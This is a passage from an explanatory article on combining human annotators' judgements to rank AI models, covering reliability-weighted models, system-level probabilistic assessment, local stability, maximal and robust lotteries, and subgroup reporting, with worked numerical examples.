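| Count them like everyone else | 32 | 68 | Y |
| Ignore them | 32 | 28 | X |
| Reverse their votes | 72 | 28 | X |

More than two thirds of the annotators prefer Y, but both kinds of reliability model rank X first. The models discount the 40 annotators' judgements about sources because those annotators like long answers.

### Which group has it backwards?

The votes alone can't determine which group of annotators is right. If an annotator has a sensitivity of 1 and two systems have d = 2, the chance of a vote for the first system is σ(2). The chance is still σ(2) if we reverse the ranking, so that d = −2, and change the sensitivity to −1. Reversing the whole ranking and the sign of every annotator's sensitivity therefore leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Crowd-BT has the same symmetry if we reverse the ranking and replace each ηₖ with 1 − ηₖ. So does a Dawid–Skene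 model with two categories if we swap the meanings of the categories.

Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they ran their model five times from random starting points without any constraint. The agreement between the results implied that two runs had given one order and three its reverse. To prevent this, they require the sensitivities to add up to 1, on the assumption that most annotators are responsible. Crowd-BT's default starting point, which treats every annotator as perfect, and Stan's prior rely on a similar assumption.

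The sensitivities can add up to 1 even when most annotators are unreliable, though. With sensitivities of −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 1.6, for example, the model treats one annotator as reliable and labels the other three anomalous.

Requiring positive sensitivities rules out the mirror image, but it doesn't guarantee that the larger group wins, because the likelihood also increases when annotators are consistent. Suppose 60 honest annotators choose X over Y 75% of the time, and twelve colluding accounts always choose Y. If everyone votes equally often, X gets 62.5% of the votes. With one vote per annotator, a vote that the model treats as a coin toss contributes −0.693 to the log-likelihood, and a vote from someone who follows their usual choice 75% of the time contributes −0.562 on average.

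- X is better and the twelve are tossing coins: 60 × (−0.562) + 12 × (−0.693) = −42.1
- Y is better and the 60 are tossing coins: 60 × (−0.693) + 12 × 0 = −41.6

The second explanation fits better, so the most likely ranking puts Y first. A program that starts by giving every annotator equal weight might stop at the first explanation. But a method for discounting bad annotators shouldn't depend on the program missing the better fit, especially when the bad annotators are more consistent than the good ones.

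### When weighting is justified

People who use these models can reply that many tasks have a right answer, and that taste is irrelevant to those tasks. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, argue this for judgements such as how hard a delivery route is. A courier's energy use is a physical quantity, even if no one can measure it for every route. Xie and colleagues attribute couriers' disagreements about it to differences in expertise, not preference.

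If that is right, ignoring reliability wastes information. Suppose two unbiased annotators estimate the same quantity, one with a typical error of 5 points and the other with a typical error of 20. Their plain average has a typical error of √(25 + 400)/2, or about 10, which is about twice the better annotator's error. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its error variance reduces the typical error to 4.9. For comparisons, Xie and colleagues prove more generally that if annotators differ in sensitivity and the model is otherwise correct, estimating the sensitivities gives more precise scores in large samples than assuming they are equal.

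In practice the benefit again looks modest. In a partly synthetic test based on the reading-level data, Kendall's τ with the true levels was 0.354 for Crowd-BT's ranking, 0.340 for plain Bradley–Terry's and 0.375 for the best of the other weighted methods. Plain Bradley–Terry's scores had smaller errors than those of any of the weighted methods.

The reply works for the factual parts of an AI evaluation, such as whether a program runs. But the majority can be wrong about a fact, so check questions, whose answers the evaluator already knows, are a better way to estimate an annotator's reliability than agreement with the others. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that a handful of check questions per annotator can correct a ranking that thousands of extra votes would leave reversed. On matters of taste, check questions can show that an annotator is paying attention, but not that their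 taste deserves less weight.

### Telling error from taste

Before giving unusual annotators less weight, an evaluator can look for evidence of why they differ. Repeating items can expose carelessness, but it doesn't let the evaluator distinguish annotators with rare tastes from those who read the scale backwards.

Asking annotators for their reasons helps to separate those two. "I thought 1 was the best score" is a mistake the evaluator can correct, "it's too long" is a preference, and "it leaves out the second dose" is a claim that someone can check. If the claim is true, the other annotators may be the ones who need less weight. Giving reasons takes time, so it makes sense to ask mainly those annotators whose judgements are far from the rest.

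Agreement within subgroups can show whether unusual annotators have something in common. Suppose everyone in the groups of 60 and 40 follows their own group's preference 90% of the time. Two people from the same group then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comparisons, and two from different groups agree on 18%. Two people drawn at random from all 100 agree about 51% of the time, which is close to what random clicking would produce. If the 40 were clicking at random instead, they would agree with each other only half the time.

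An evaluator who groups annotators by their votes should not measure agreement on those same votes, because the grouping itself makes members seem to agree. The evaluator can instead form the groups from half of the items and measure agreement on the other half, or group annotators by something other than their votes, such as language or profession.

The twelve coordinated accounts would pass all of these tests. Each account's judgements are always consistent, all twelve accounts agree perfectly, and the people running them can copy a plausible reason. Detecting them requires evidence other than the judgements, such as when the accounts were opened and who is paying for them.

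## Can annotators be asked to judge whole systems instead?

Ratings and pairwise comparisons are judgements of single outputs, so the evaluator has to infer which system each annotator prefers. The evaluator could instead ask annotators directly. In 2022, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed a way to do this, called system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA).

### How SPA works

Someone who has read five stories from each of two systems can't be certain which system they prefer, because the next five might change their mind. SPA therefore asks for a probability:

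1. Recruit annotators who represent the population whose preferences matter. Draw a few prompts at random for each annotator, and show them one output from each system for every prompt.
2. Ask each annotator for the percentage chance that system X is better than system Y. An answer of 100 means they are certain that X is better, and 50 means they have no idea.
3. As an optional filter, also ask for the chance that Y is better than X, and drop anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. If there are several pairs of systems, one failure is enough.
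4. Average the answers about X, and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from 50% by more than chance would explain.

The method assumes that annotators' stated probabilities are unbiased, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. It also assumes that each annotator's probabilities for X and Y add up to 1, and that both are 0.5 exactly when the annotator is indifferent.

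SPA requires much less of annotators than averaging ratings does. One annotator can judge systems by their worst output and another by how often each one wins, and neither has to use a rating scale the same way as the others. Each annotator also answers each question once, so nobody gets extra weight by doing more work.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky added the filter to remove people who don't understand probability, but it only catches answers that add up to too much. It removes someone who gives X a 60% chance of being better and Y a 60% chance, but allows someone who answers 20% both times, even though those answers are further from adding up to 100%. If the evaluator averages only the answers about X, the second person counts as fairly confident that Y is better. The evaluator could also drop anyone whose answers add up to less than 90%, or average each person's first answer with 100 minus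 their second, which turns the two 20s into (20 + 80)/2 = 50.

### Four sizes of GPT-3 and a human writer

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested SPA against mean ratings on stories by four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). The fifth "system" was the people who had answered the same prompts in WritingPrompts, a collection of stories from Reddit. Each of 90 crowd workers read five prompts and all five systems' stories for each, without knowing which stories were written by people. They then answered five SPA questions and rated one story from each system on a scale of 1 to 5.

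The researchers expected annotators to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer human writers to ada, and to have no preference between human writers and davinci. The percentages in brackets are significance levels, corrected for multiple comparisons.

| First and second system | Expected preference | SPA: average probability that the first is better | Mean rating of the first minus the second |
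|---|---|---|---|
| ada, human | Human | 0.420 (10%) | −0.822 (1%) |
| babbage, ada | babbage | 0.688 (1%) | +0.644 (1%) |
| curie, babbage | curie | 0.630 (1%) | +0.322 (not significant) |
| davinci, curie | davinci | 0.575 (1%) | +0.244 (not significant) |
| human, davinci | None | 0.544 (not significant) | −0.389 (10%) |

Using a lenient significance threshold of 10%, the researchers found that SPA matched all five expectations and mean ratings matched two. At the more usual 5%, SPA matches four and the ratings match three, because SPA no longer shows a preference for human writers over ada and the ratings no longer show one for davinci over human writers. The ratings also put curie above babbage and davinci above curie, as expected, but not by a significant margin.

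### Were the expectations right?

Nobody had independently established that larger models write better stories for these annotators and prompts, though it's reasonable to expect. The models also differed in version, since the experiment used version 002 of davinci, which OpenAI later classed as GPT-3.5, and version 001 of the other three.

The expected tie between davinci and human writers is more doubtful. It comes from *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), in which people guessed whether a person or a machine had written a text. For stories, they guessed correctly 62% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 48% when it was the original davinci. But people who guess at chance can still prefer one writer's stories to the other's. Clark and colleagues found that most participants underestimated what machines could write, and a reader who assumes that the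 better story must be the human one will guess wrong whenever davinci wrote the better one.

Davinci was rated above human writers, a result Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call "likely incorrect". But *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) found the same result on WritingPrompts with an earlier version of davinci. Crowd workers rated its stories higher on average than human ones for fluency, coherence, relevance, logic and interest, and so did a separate group of university volunteers who read stories from different prompts. For interest, the crowd workers' averages were 3.47 for davinci and 2.97 for humans, while the volunteers' were nearly equal at 3.82 and 3.78.

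These are ratings too, so they could share whatever fault SPA is supposed to avoid. But Xie and colleagues had cut the human stories off after ten sentences, often before any proper ending, which they offer as a reason why readers might really have preferred the machine's stories. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also trimmed human stories, so that none was longer than the longest machine-written story for the same prompt.

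### Was the comparison with ratings fair?

Annotators read all five of a writer's stories before answering the SPA questions, but they rated only the first. If they had rated all five, averaging could have made the standard error of the ratings up to √5 (about 2.2) times smaller. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought rating 25 stories would be onerous, and they wanted the same number of data points for each method. Using equal numbers allows a fair comparison of what evaluators learn from one answer, but it doesn't show that ratings misrepresent preferences.

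They argue that too little data can't be the explanation, because all their tests had a statistical power of nearly 1 even at a significance threshold of 0.001. Power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size, and they used the size they had observed. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that power calculated this way depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. In ordinary tests like these, a non-significant result always has low observed power.

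Take curie's lead over babbage in the ratings. If the correction covered the five rating tests, this lead missed the 10% level because its p-value was above 0.05, which means that its test statistic was below about 1.96. Significance at 0.001 requires about 3.29. If the true difference equals the observed one, the chance of reaching that threshold is at most

P(Z > 3.29 − 1.96) = P(Z > 1.33) ≈ 0.09,

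where Z is a standard normal variable. The power at the observed difference was therefore at most about 9%, not nearly 100%.

The tie between davinci and human writers has a similar problem, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. Hoenig and Heisey recommend an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter and checks whether the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. The standard error here was probably about 0.04, judging from the significance level of the comparison between ada and human writers. A 90% interval around 0.544 would then run from about 0.48 to 0.61, which includes the 0.575 that counted as a clear preference when davinci was compared with curie.

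The wording of the questions may have helped SPA as well. In three of the four comparisons with an expected winner, the question named that winner first, so a general tendency to give high answers would have looked like success. The exception asked whether ada was better than the human writer, and it produced SPA's weakest significant result. Annotators were less sure that human writers beat ada (0.58) than that babbage did (0.688), which is odd if they thought human writers were as good as davinci. If every answer was five points too high, the two figures become 0.63 and 0.638, and davinci's lead over curie shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.5. Nobody knows whether there was such a bias, because the researchers didn't ask the reverse questions or apply their filter in this experiment. (Human stories on Reddit also vary a lot in quality, which could make annotators less sure about them.)

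The instructions threaten the assumption of unbiased answers more directly. They warned workers of losing their pay if "your answers are unusually different from other survey respondents". A worker with unusual tastes therefore had a reason to guess what everyone else would say.

### How many outputs should each annotator see?

In a second experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared two versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. One received prompts as written, and the other received them with the words in random order, so that "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". Annotators judged which version made better images for the original prompt after seeing one, two, four or eight images from each. The researchers presented the four comparisons as involving eight different systems, to keep annotators from carrying over what they had learned from one comparison to the next.

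Annotators preferred the unscrambled version at every number of images. They generally became more certain as they saw more, though going from four to eight made less difference than going from two to four. But they were surprisingly certain after seeing one image from each version. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this was because people failed to imagine how much one system's images can vary, and recommend showing at least four outputs per system. If annotators can be overconfident after one image, they may also be overconfident after five stories. Certainty also depends on how much people have seen, so an average of 0.7 from one study isn't comparable with 0.7 from another that showed more outputs.

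This time the researchers asked each question in both directions. Before filtering, annotators were less willing to say that a system was probably worse than to say that its rival was probably better. This kind of bias could have affected the story experiment. After filtering, the two directions gave matching results. But only 29 of the 60 recruits remained, and an evaluator who discards half the annotators can't be confident that the rest still represent the population.

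Annotators who read only a few outputs will also probably miss rare failures. Suppose one output in 100 from system X is offensive. An annotator who reads five has a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance of seeing one, so only about four people in a panel of 90 would. Those four might be certain that X is worse while most of the others prefer it, and they would look aberrant even if all 90 had the same taste.

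### Has anyone used SPA since?

No independent replication of the 2022 experiments seems to exist, and evaluators have largely kept to judging single outputs. Xie and colleagues cite the criticism of rating scales but still use them, on the grounds that their two groups of annotators agreed. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) uses "outcome-level relative assessment", the term that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply to pairwise comparisons of single outputs. (Translation researchers do use the abbreviation SPA, but for something else. In *TASER* (2025), for example, it stands for soft pairwise accuracy, a measure of how well an automatic metric agrees with human judgements.)

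*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, rating scales with a few points in 22% and numeric scales in 21%. The list of formats has no category for judgements of whole systems. Among the papers that gave the number of annotators, the median was three. SPA would be a poor fit for such small panels, because one of three annotators can move the average by 33 percentage points.

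The evidence for SPA consists of two experiments by its inventors on systems from 2022. They suggest that people can give useful answers about whole systems after a little reading, but not that SPA is more accurate than a well-designed set of ratings.

### From one annotator to a group

In SPA, each annotator decides how to get from outputs to a preference between systems. The evaluator still has to combine the annotators' answers, and does so by averaging them.

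The average limits the influence of unusual annotators. One of n annotators can move it by at most 1/n, or 1.1 percentage points in a panel of 90. Suppose that, in the example of five annotators, the first four are each 60% sure that Y is better than X and the fifth is certain that X is better. The average probability for Y is (4 × 0.6 + 0)/5 = 0.48, so X still wins. But Y would win with six annotators like the first four, whereas it would need 38 if the evaluator averaged raw scores.

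A shared range from 0 to 1 does not by itself make annotators' answers comparable, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say it does. Annotators use ratings from 0 to 100 differently, even though those also share a range. But unlike ratings, an evaluator could test probabilities. If annotators who say 70% then read many more outputs, about 70% of them should end up preferring the system they favoured.

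Even perfectly accurate probabilities measure confidence, not strength of preference. Someone who is certain that X is slightly better moves the average five times as far from 50% as someone who is 60% sure that Y is much better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that SPA doesn't measure the size of a preference, and that a new system might not be worth adopting even if everyone is sure it's an improvement.

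Nor does SPA avoid majority cycles. Suppose three annotators have the orders from Condorcet's example and each is 90% sure of every preference:

| Annotator | Order | X better than Y | Y better than Z | Z better than X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Y, Z, X | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Z, X, Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The group seems to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. With 30 annotators of each kind, the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.001 for each average's difference from 0.5, confirming the cycle. Having annotators read more wouldn't help either. As they became more certain, their answers would approach 0 or 1, and the average would become the share of annotators who prefer one system to the other, which is an ordinary majority vote.

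A full ranking also requires many questions. The story experiment covered only five of the ten possible pairs, and comparing every pair of ten systems would take 45 questions. With all the answers, an evaluator could rank systems by their average probability of being better than their rivals. This always gives a transitive ranking, but like the Borda count, it lets judgements about a third system change the order of the other two. In the example above, all three systems would tie at 0.5.

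## What should be reported when annotators truly disagree?

Some annotators will want different things however evaluators word their questions, and a single ranking can hide this. Haghtalab and colleagues compare two populations of users. In the first, 60% rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse, while the second is more mixed. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so any rule that uses only those shares must give both the same ranking. The Borda count, for example, ranks the models from a to f in both.

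Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the second population, all users find their favourite, which is model a for 50% of them, b for 30% and c for 20%. In the first population, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least.

The populations differ in which preferences go together in one person, so an evaluator needs several comparisons from the same user to tell the populations apart. Halpern and colleagues give a simpler case. One answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The answers have equal total value, but an evaluator who wants to avoid dividing people would choose the first. The evaluator can't identify that answer from one comparison per annotator, but under mild conditions, two per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population.

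### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues propose ranking models so that no large group of users is left out. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model missing from it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a locally stable list for every k.

In the first population, the list a, b, c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is over the limit of a third. Replacing c with f fixes this because everyone's favourite is then on the list.

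Under this limit, annotators have a claim to a place on the list only if enough of them want the same model. With 1,000 annotators and a top-ten list, more than 100 people must prefer the same missing model to all ten. Twelve coordinated accounts can't force a model onto the list unless many other people also want it. Even 400 dissatisfied people can't do so if their favourites are scattered over many models. A single annotator has a claim only if the list has more places than there are annotators. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether an unusual judgement was careless or sincere, but sincere tastes that few annotators share go unrepresented.

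Local stability puts no restriction on first place, because the limit is 100% when k is 1. Even a model that everyone dislikes could come first. Local stability can also be satisfied by a top ten with only one model that a faction of 40% likes, though the faction might claim four places. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a stronger condition that gives groups places in proportion to their size. They prove that an evaluator can't reliably check this condition for a list of k models by asking users to rank only k models at a time.

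### How the algorithm fills the list

The algorithm fills the list in rounds:

1. Find a lottery over short lists of k/2 models such that, for any given model, a random user prefers it to everything on a randomly drawn list at most about 2/k of the time.
2. Choose the short list in this lottery that satisfies the most users. A user counts as satisfied if the best model on the chosen list is at least as good, for them, as the best on at least a quarter of the lists in the lottery.
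3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat the process for the others, with half as many places each time.

There is always a list that leaves at most about a quarter of the round's users unsatisfied. Some satisfied users may still prefer a missing model to everything on the chosen list. But they must then also prefer it to at least a quarter of the lists in the lottery. Since such preferences occur at most 2/k of the time overall, these users make up at most 4 × 2/k = 8/k of the population. In the second round, half as many places double this limit to 16/k, but it applies to at most a quarter of the population, which gives 4/k. Adding up the rounds gives

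8/k + 4/k + 2/k + … = 16/k.

So for any model missing from the list, at most about 16/k of users prefer it to every model on the list, whereas local stability requires at most 1/k. Errors in estimating users' preferences add a little to this limit. To get a full ranking, the algorithm joins lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, which weakens the guarantee to about 64/k. For the first 64 places, that limit is at least 100% of users, so it guarantees nothing.

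The algorithm did much better in simulations based on LMArena votes. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and assigned each simulated user to one category. Each user's ranking of the models roughly matched the ranking from the votes in that category. When users stayed very close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five were both unstable. With more variation, only the top five was unstable, and with a great deal of variation, both were stable. The algorithm's rankings were stable at every length.

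These failures are milder than they sound. The missing model was almost certainly an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first in two categories with 30% of the users but sixth in the Bradley–Terry ranking. The finished version was already first in that ranking and came second in the larger of the two categories. Many of the "unrepresented" users therefore had a close substitute at the top of the ranking, which local stability does not take into account.

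The method also needs many comparisons from each user. In a sample run with 39,080 simulated users, the median user made 24 comparisons and the busiest made 95. A standard sorting method could recover a consistent person's entire ranking of 20 models in at most 69 comparisons. A variant that adds one model at a time needed a median of 5 comparisons per user and a maximum of 45, but it used 74,150 users and has no proven guarantee. Real visitors vote much less. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, found only 115 people with at least 25 votes among 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena. The algorithm must also choose each pair based on earlier answers, so it can't use votes a site has already collected, and it assumes users never contradict themselves.

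### Maximal lotteries

An evaluator can also answer disagreement with probabilities instead of an order. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a model without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the majority margin, the share of annotators who prefer the first player's model minus the share who prefer the second's. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. A maximal lottery is a random way of choosing that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. If Mᵢⱼ is the margin of model i over model j, the probabilities pᵢ make the worst of the sums

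Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ, taken over all opponents j,

as large as possible. That worst sum is always exactly zero.

A Condorcet winner gets all the probability. In Condorcet's cycle of three systems, each system has a probability of one third, as in rock, paper, scissors. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the result, however similar it is. They also report a proof that, if annotators rarely choose the worse option by chance, no rule using only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a smaller loss of total utility than maximal lotteries. In that case, the Borda count's worst-case loss is at least about twice as bad.

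However, maximal lotteries use only pairwise shares, so they give all the probability to model a in both of Haghtalab and colleagues' populations. They can also change abruptly when the mix of users changes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of users and three models. The last two columns show the results when the first group makes up 55% or 45% of the population.

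| Comparison | First group | Second group | Combined, 55% first group | Combined, 45% first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 over 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 over 3 | 80% | 20% | 53% | 47% |

At 55%, model 1 beats both rivals and gets all the probability. At 45%, the three models form a cycle, in which each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.6 between models 2 and 3, 0.06 between 1 and 3, and 0.6 between 1 and 2, so models 1, 2 and 3 get probabilities of about 0.48, 0.05 and 0.48. If models 1 and 3 were almost tied, a single annotator could move half of the probability from one to the other.

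### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues respond with robust lotteries, which do as well as possible under the least favourable mix of groups. The evaluator starts from the groups' actual shares and chooses ρ, the largest share of the total weight that may move between groups. With ρ = 0, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, the least favourable mix can consist entirely of any one group.

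In the example, the robust lottery for ρ = 1 picks model 1 with probability 2/3, model 2 with probability 1/3 and model 3 with probability 0. This lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons in each group, whichever model it faces. Model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 in the second group, and the 0.48, 0.05, 0.48 lottery would win only 34% against model 1 in the first. But the robust lottery picks model 2 a third of the time, although 80% of each group prefers model 1 to it. It includes model 2 only because model 2 does well against model 3. A lottery with a good worst-case win rate may therefore still fail to give each group something it likes.

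Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, grouped by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery also gave some to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, larger values of ρ improved results for the worst-served languages and slightly worsened them for the best-served.

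The gap between the win rate on the votes used for fitting and the win rate on unseen votes also fell, from about 6 percentage points to 2. This is weaker evidence, because a lottery that ignored the votes would have no gap.

### How much should a small group count?

With ρ = 1, the size of a group has no effect on a robust lottery. For the two opposite factions, which rank the models from a to f and from f to a, the lottery gives a and f half the probability each, even if the factions are 99% and 1% of users. If the evaluator counted one unusual annotator in a hundred as a group, that person would control half of the result. A smaller ρ prevents this, so choosing ρ means deciding how much power a minority should have. With ρ = 0.1, the 1% can count for at most 11%, so model a gets all the probability.

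Results from small groups are also noisy. The Chinese prompts in the LMArena data received 2,565 votes, or about ten for each of the 253 pairs of models. Languages disagreed most often on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4. Voters favoured Opus 4 on English prompts and Gemini on Chinese, Polish and Russian ones, but the pair received 54 votes on English prompts, 5 on Chinese, 17 on Polish and 10 on Russian. If two models are equally good, all three smaller groups will lean against the English one about one time in eight by chance, so a search through 253 pairs should turn up some striking reversals.

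Someone also has to choose the groups. Khalaf and colleagues used prompt language because the LMArena data contained no other information about the voters. They also applied the method to Petrova and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, grouping people by ethnicity and by politics. Yet Petrova and colleagues had found an average shift of 2.8 places by age, about twice the shift by ethnicity (1.3) or politics (1.5). A lottery that protects every ethnic group may still serve one age group badly. Local stability avoids this problem because it applies to any large enough set of users, whether or not anyone has named it.

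Many readers want one ranking, for instance because a company has to choose one model for all its staff. A lottery doesn't give them a ranking, though they can treat the models with positive probability as a shortlist. A locally stable ranking looks like what they want but is easy to misread. In the first of Haghtalab and colleagues' populations, the order a, f, b, c, d, e is stable, although 60% of users prefer b to f. A reader choosing one model for everyone might wrongly conclude that f is the second-best choice.

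### Reporting by subgroup

A simpler option is to publish an ordinary overall ranking together with results for each subgroup. Petrova and colleagues do this with an extended Bradley–Terry model, in which each chatbot has a common strength plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. For the overall ranking, they weight the adjustments by each group's share in census data, so a group doesn't gain influence just because more of its members took part.

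The model also uses partial pooling, which pulls uncertain group results towards the overall result. In the simplest case, if a group differs from the whole population by d, the adjusted difference is

d × τ²/(τ² + s²),

where τ is the typical size of real differences between groups and s is the standard error of this group's result. Suppose d is 10 points and τ is 3. For a large group with a standard error of 1, the adjusted difference is 9 points. For a small group with a standard error of 6, it is only 2. Partial pooling keeps one loud annotator from defining a small group's published taste, but it also hides a small group that really is different until the evaluator has recruited enough of its members. Petrova and colleagues collected at least 1,848 comparisons for each of their 22 groups.

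Their results show why both rankings are useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, so most readers who need a single choice can use it. But Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55, which matters to anyone building a product for either group. The statistical model adds the three adjustments together, so it can't represent a preference found only among, say, young Hispanic Democrats.

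Subgroup tables are less reliable when the groups are small. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of language models on marketing ideas, found broadly consistent results among participants aged 25 to 64. The largest shifts were in groups with fewer than 200 evaluations, such as people aged 18 to 24 (192 evaluations) and 65 to 74 (97), and the paper warns that these shifts may be due to chance. In the larger groups, most models' strengths were within 0.15 of zero. A model at the top of that range would beat one at the bottom only 57% of the time, so a small change in opinion could move a model several places. Evaluators should therefore publish each group's strengths and their uncertainty as well as the ranks.

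### Does everyone need a separate ranking?

A subgroup can be as small as one person. Gârbacea and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall one was only 0.04, and the researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

Their own data suggest that much of this disagreement is noise. They also ranked the models for each user with Elo, a chess rating system that starts every model on the same score and adjusts it after each comparison. The Elo rankings, calculated from the same votes, had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking. If people's tastes had nothing to do with the overall ranking, there shouldn't have been such a clear relationship. The data covered 20 models, which form 190 pairs, but the average user had entered only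 59 different prompts. With so few votes, a model may win or lose every comparison, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit then has no finite estimate of its strength. A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than with other people's votes.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate how much users lose when everyone gets the same model. They fitted a model of users' tastes to about 115,000 Arena votes and simulated different ways of assigning ten language models to users. If each user got the one model that suited them best, 53% would get something other than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model for the average user. But these personal choices would win only 55% of comparisons against Gemini. So the average user loses little by using Gemini, even though more than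 half of users may prefer another model.

That average could hide a few people who lose a great deal. Fradkin and colleagues also assume that most tastes follow bell curves, which rules out two separate camps like the 60% and 40%.

The gains were larger when the simulation chose among finished answers using both the prompt and the user's tastes. These choices won 65% of comparisons, compared with 54% when it used the prompt alone. Describing the user's tastes to Gemini worked about as well. On 100 prompts, the resulting answers won 68% of comparisons with its ordinary answers. If a user can get shorter answers by asking for them, it helps to know that annotators disagreed about length. An evaluator should therefore report what annotators disagreed about as well as who disagreed.

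### Publishing the judgements themselves

Subgroup results show only the divisions that the evaluator thought to look for. Publishing every judgement with an anonymous ID for its annotator lets others look for different divisions. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) treats disagreement as useful information for both training and evaluating models.

Readers also need a summary, and even a simple one can show how annotators disagree. A table of annotators' first choices would distinguish Haghtalab and colleagues' two populations. When annotators have rated two systems, a chart of each annotator's rating difference would show whether a small average gap comes from general indifference or from two opposed camps.

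The summary should also include ties. When Petrova and colleagues asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. A safety ranking that left out ties would use only about a third of the judgements and hide the most common answer.

For the five annotators who rated X, Y and Z, the evaluator can print the whole table of scores. Above the table, the report could give the majority's order (Y, X, Z) and state that four annotators prefer Y to X by 1 to 3 points, while one prefers X to Y by 85. That annotator's reason for giving Y a 10 should appear beside the score.
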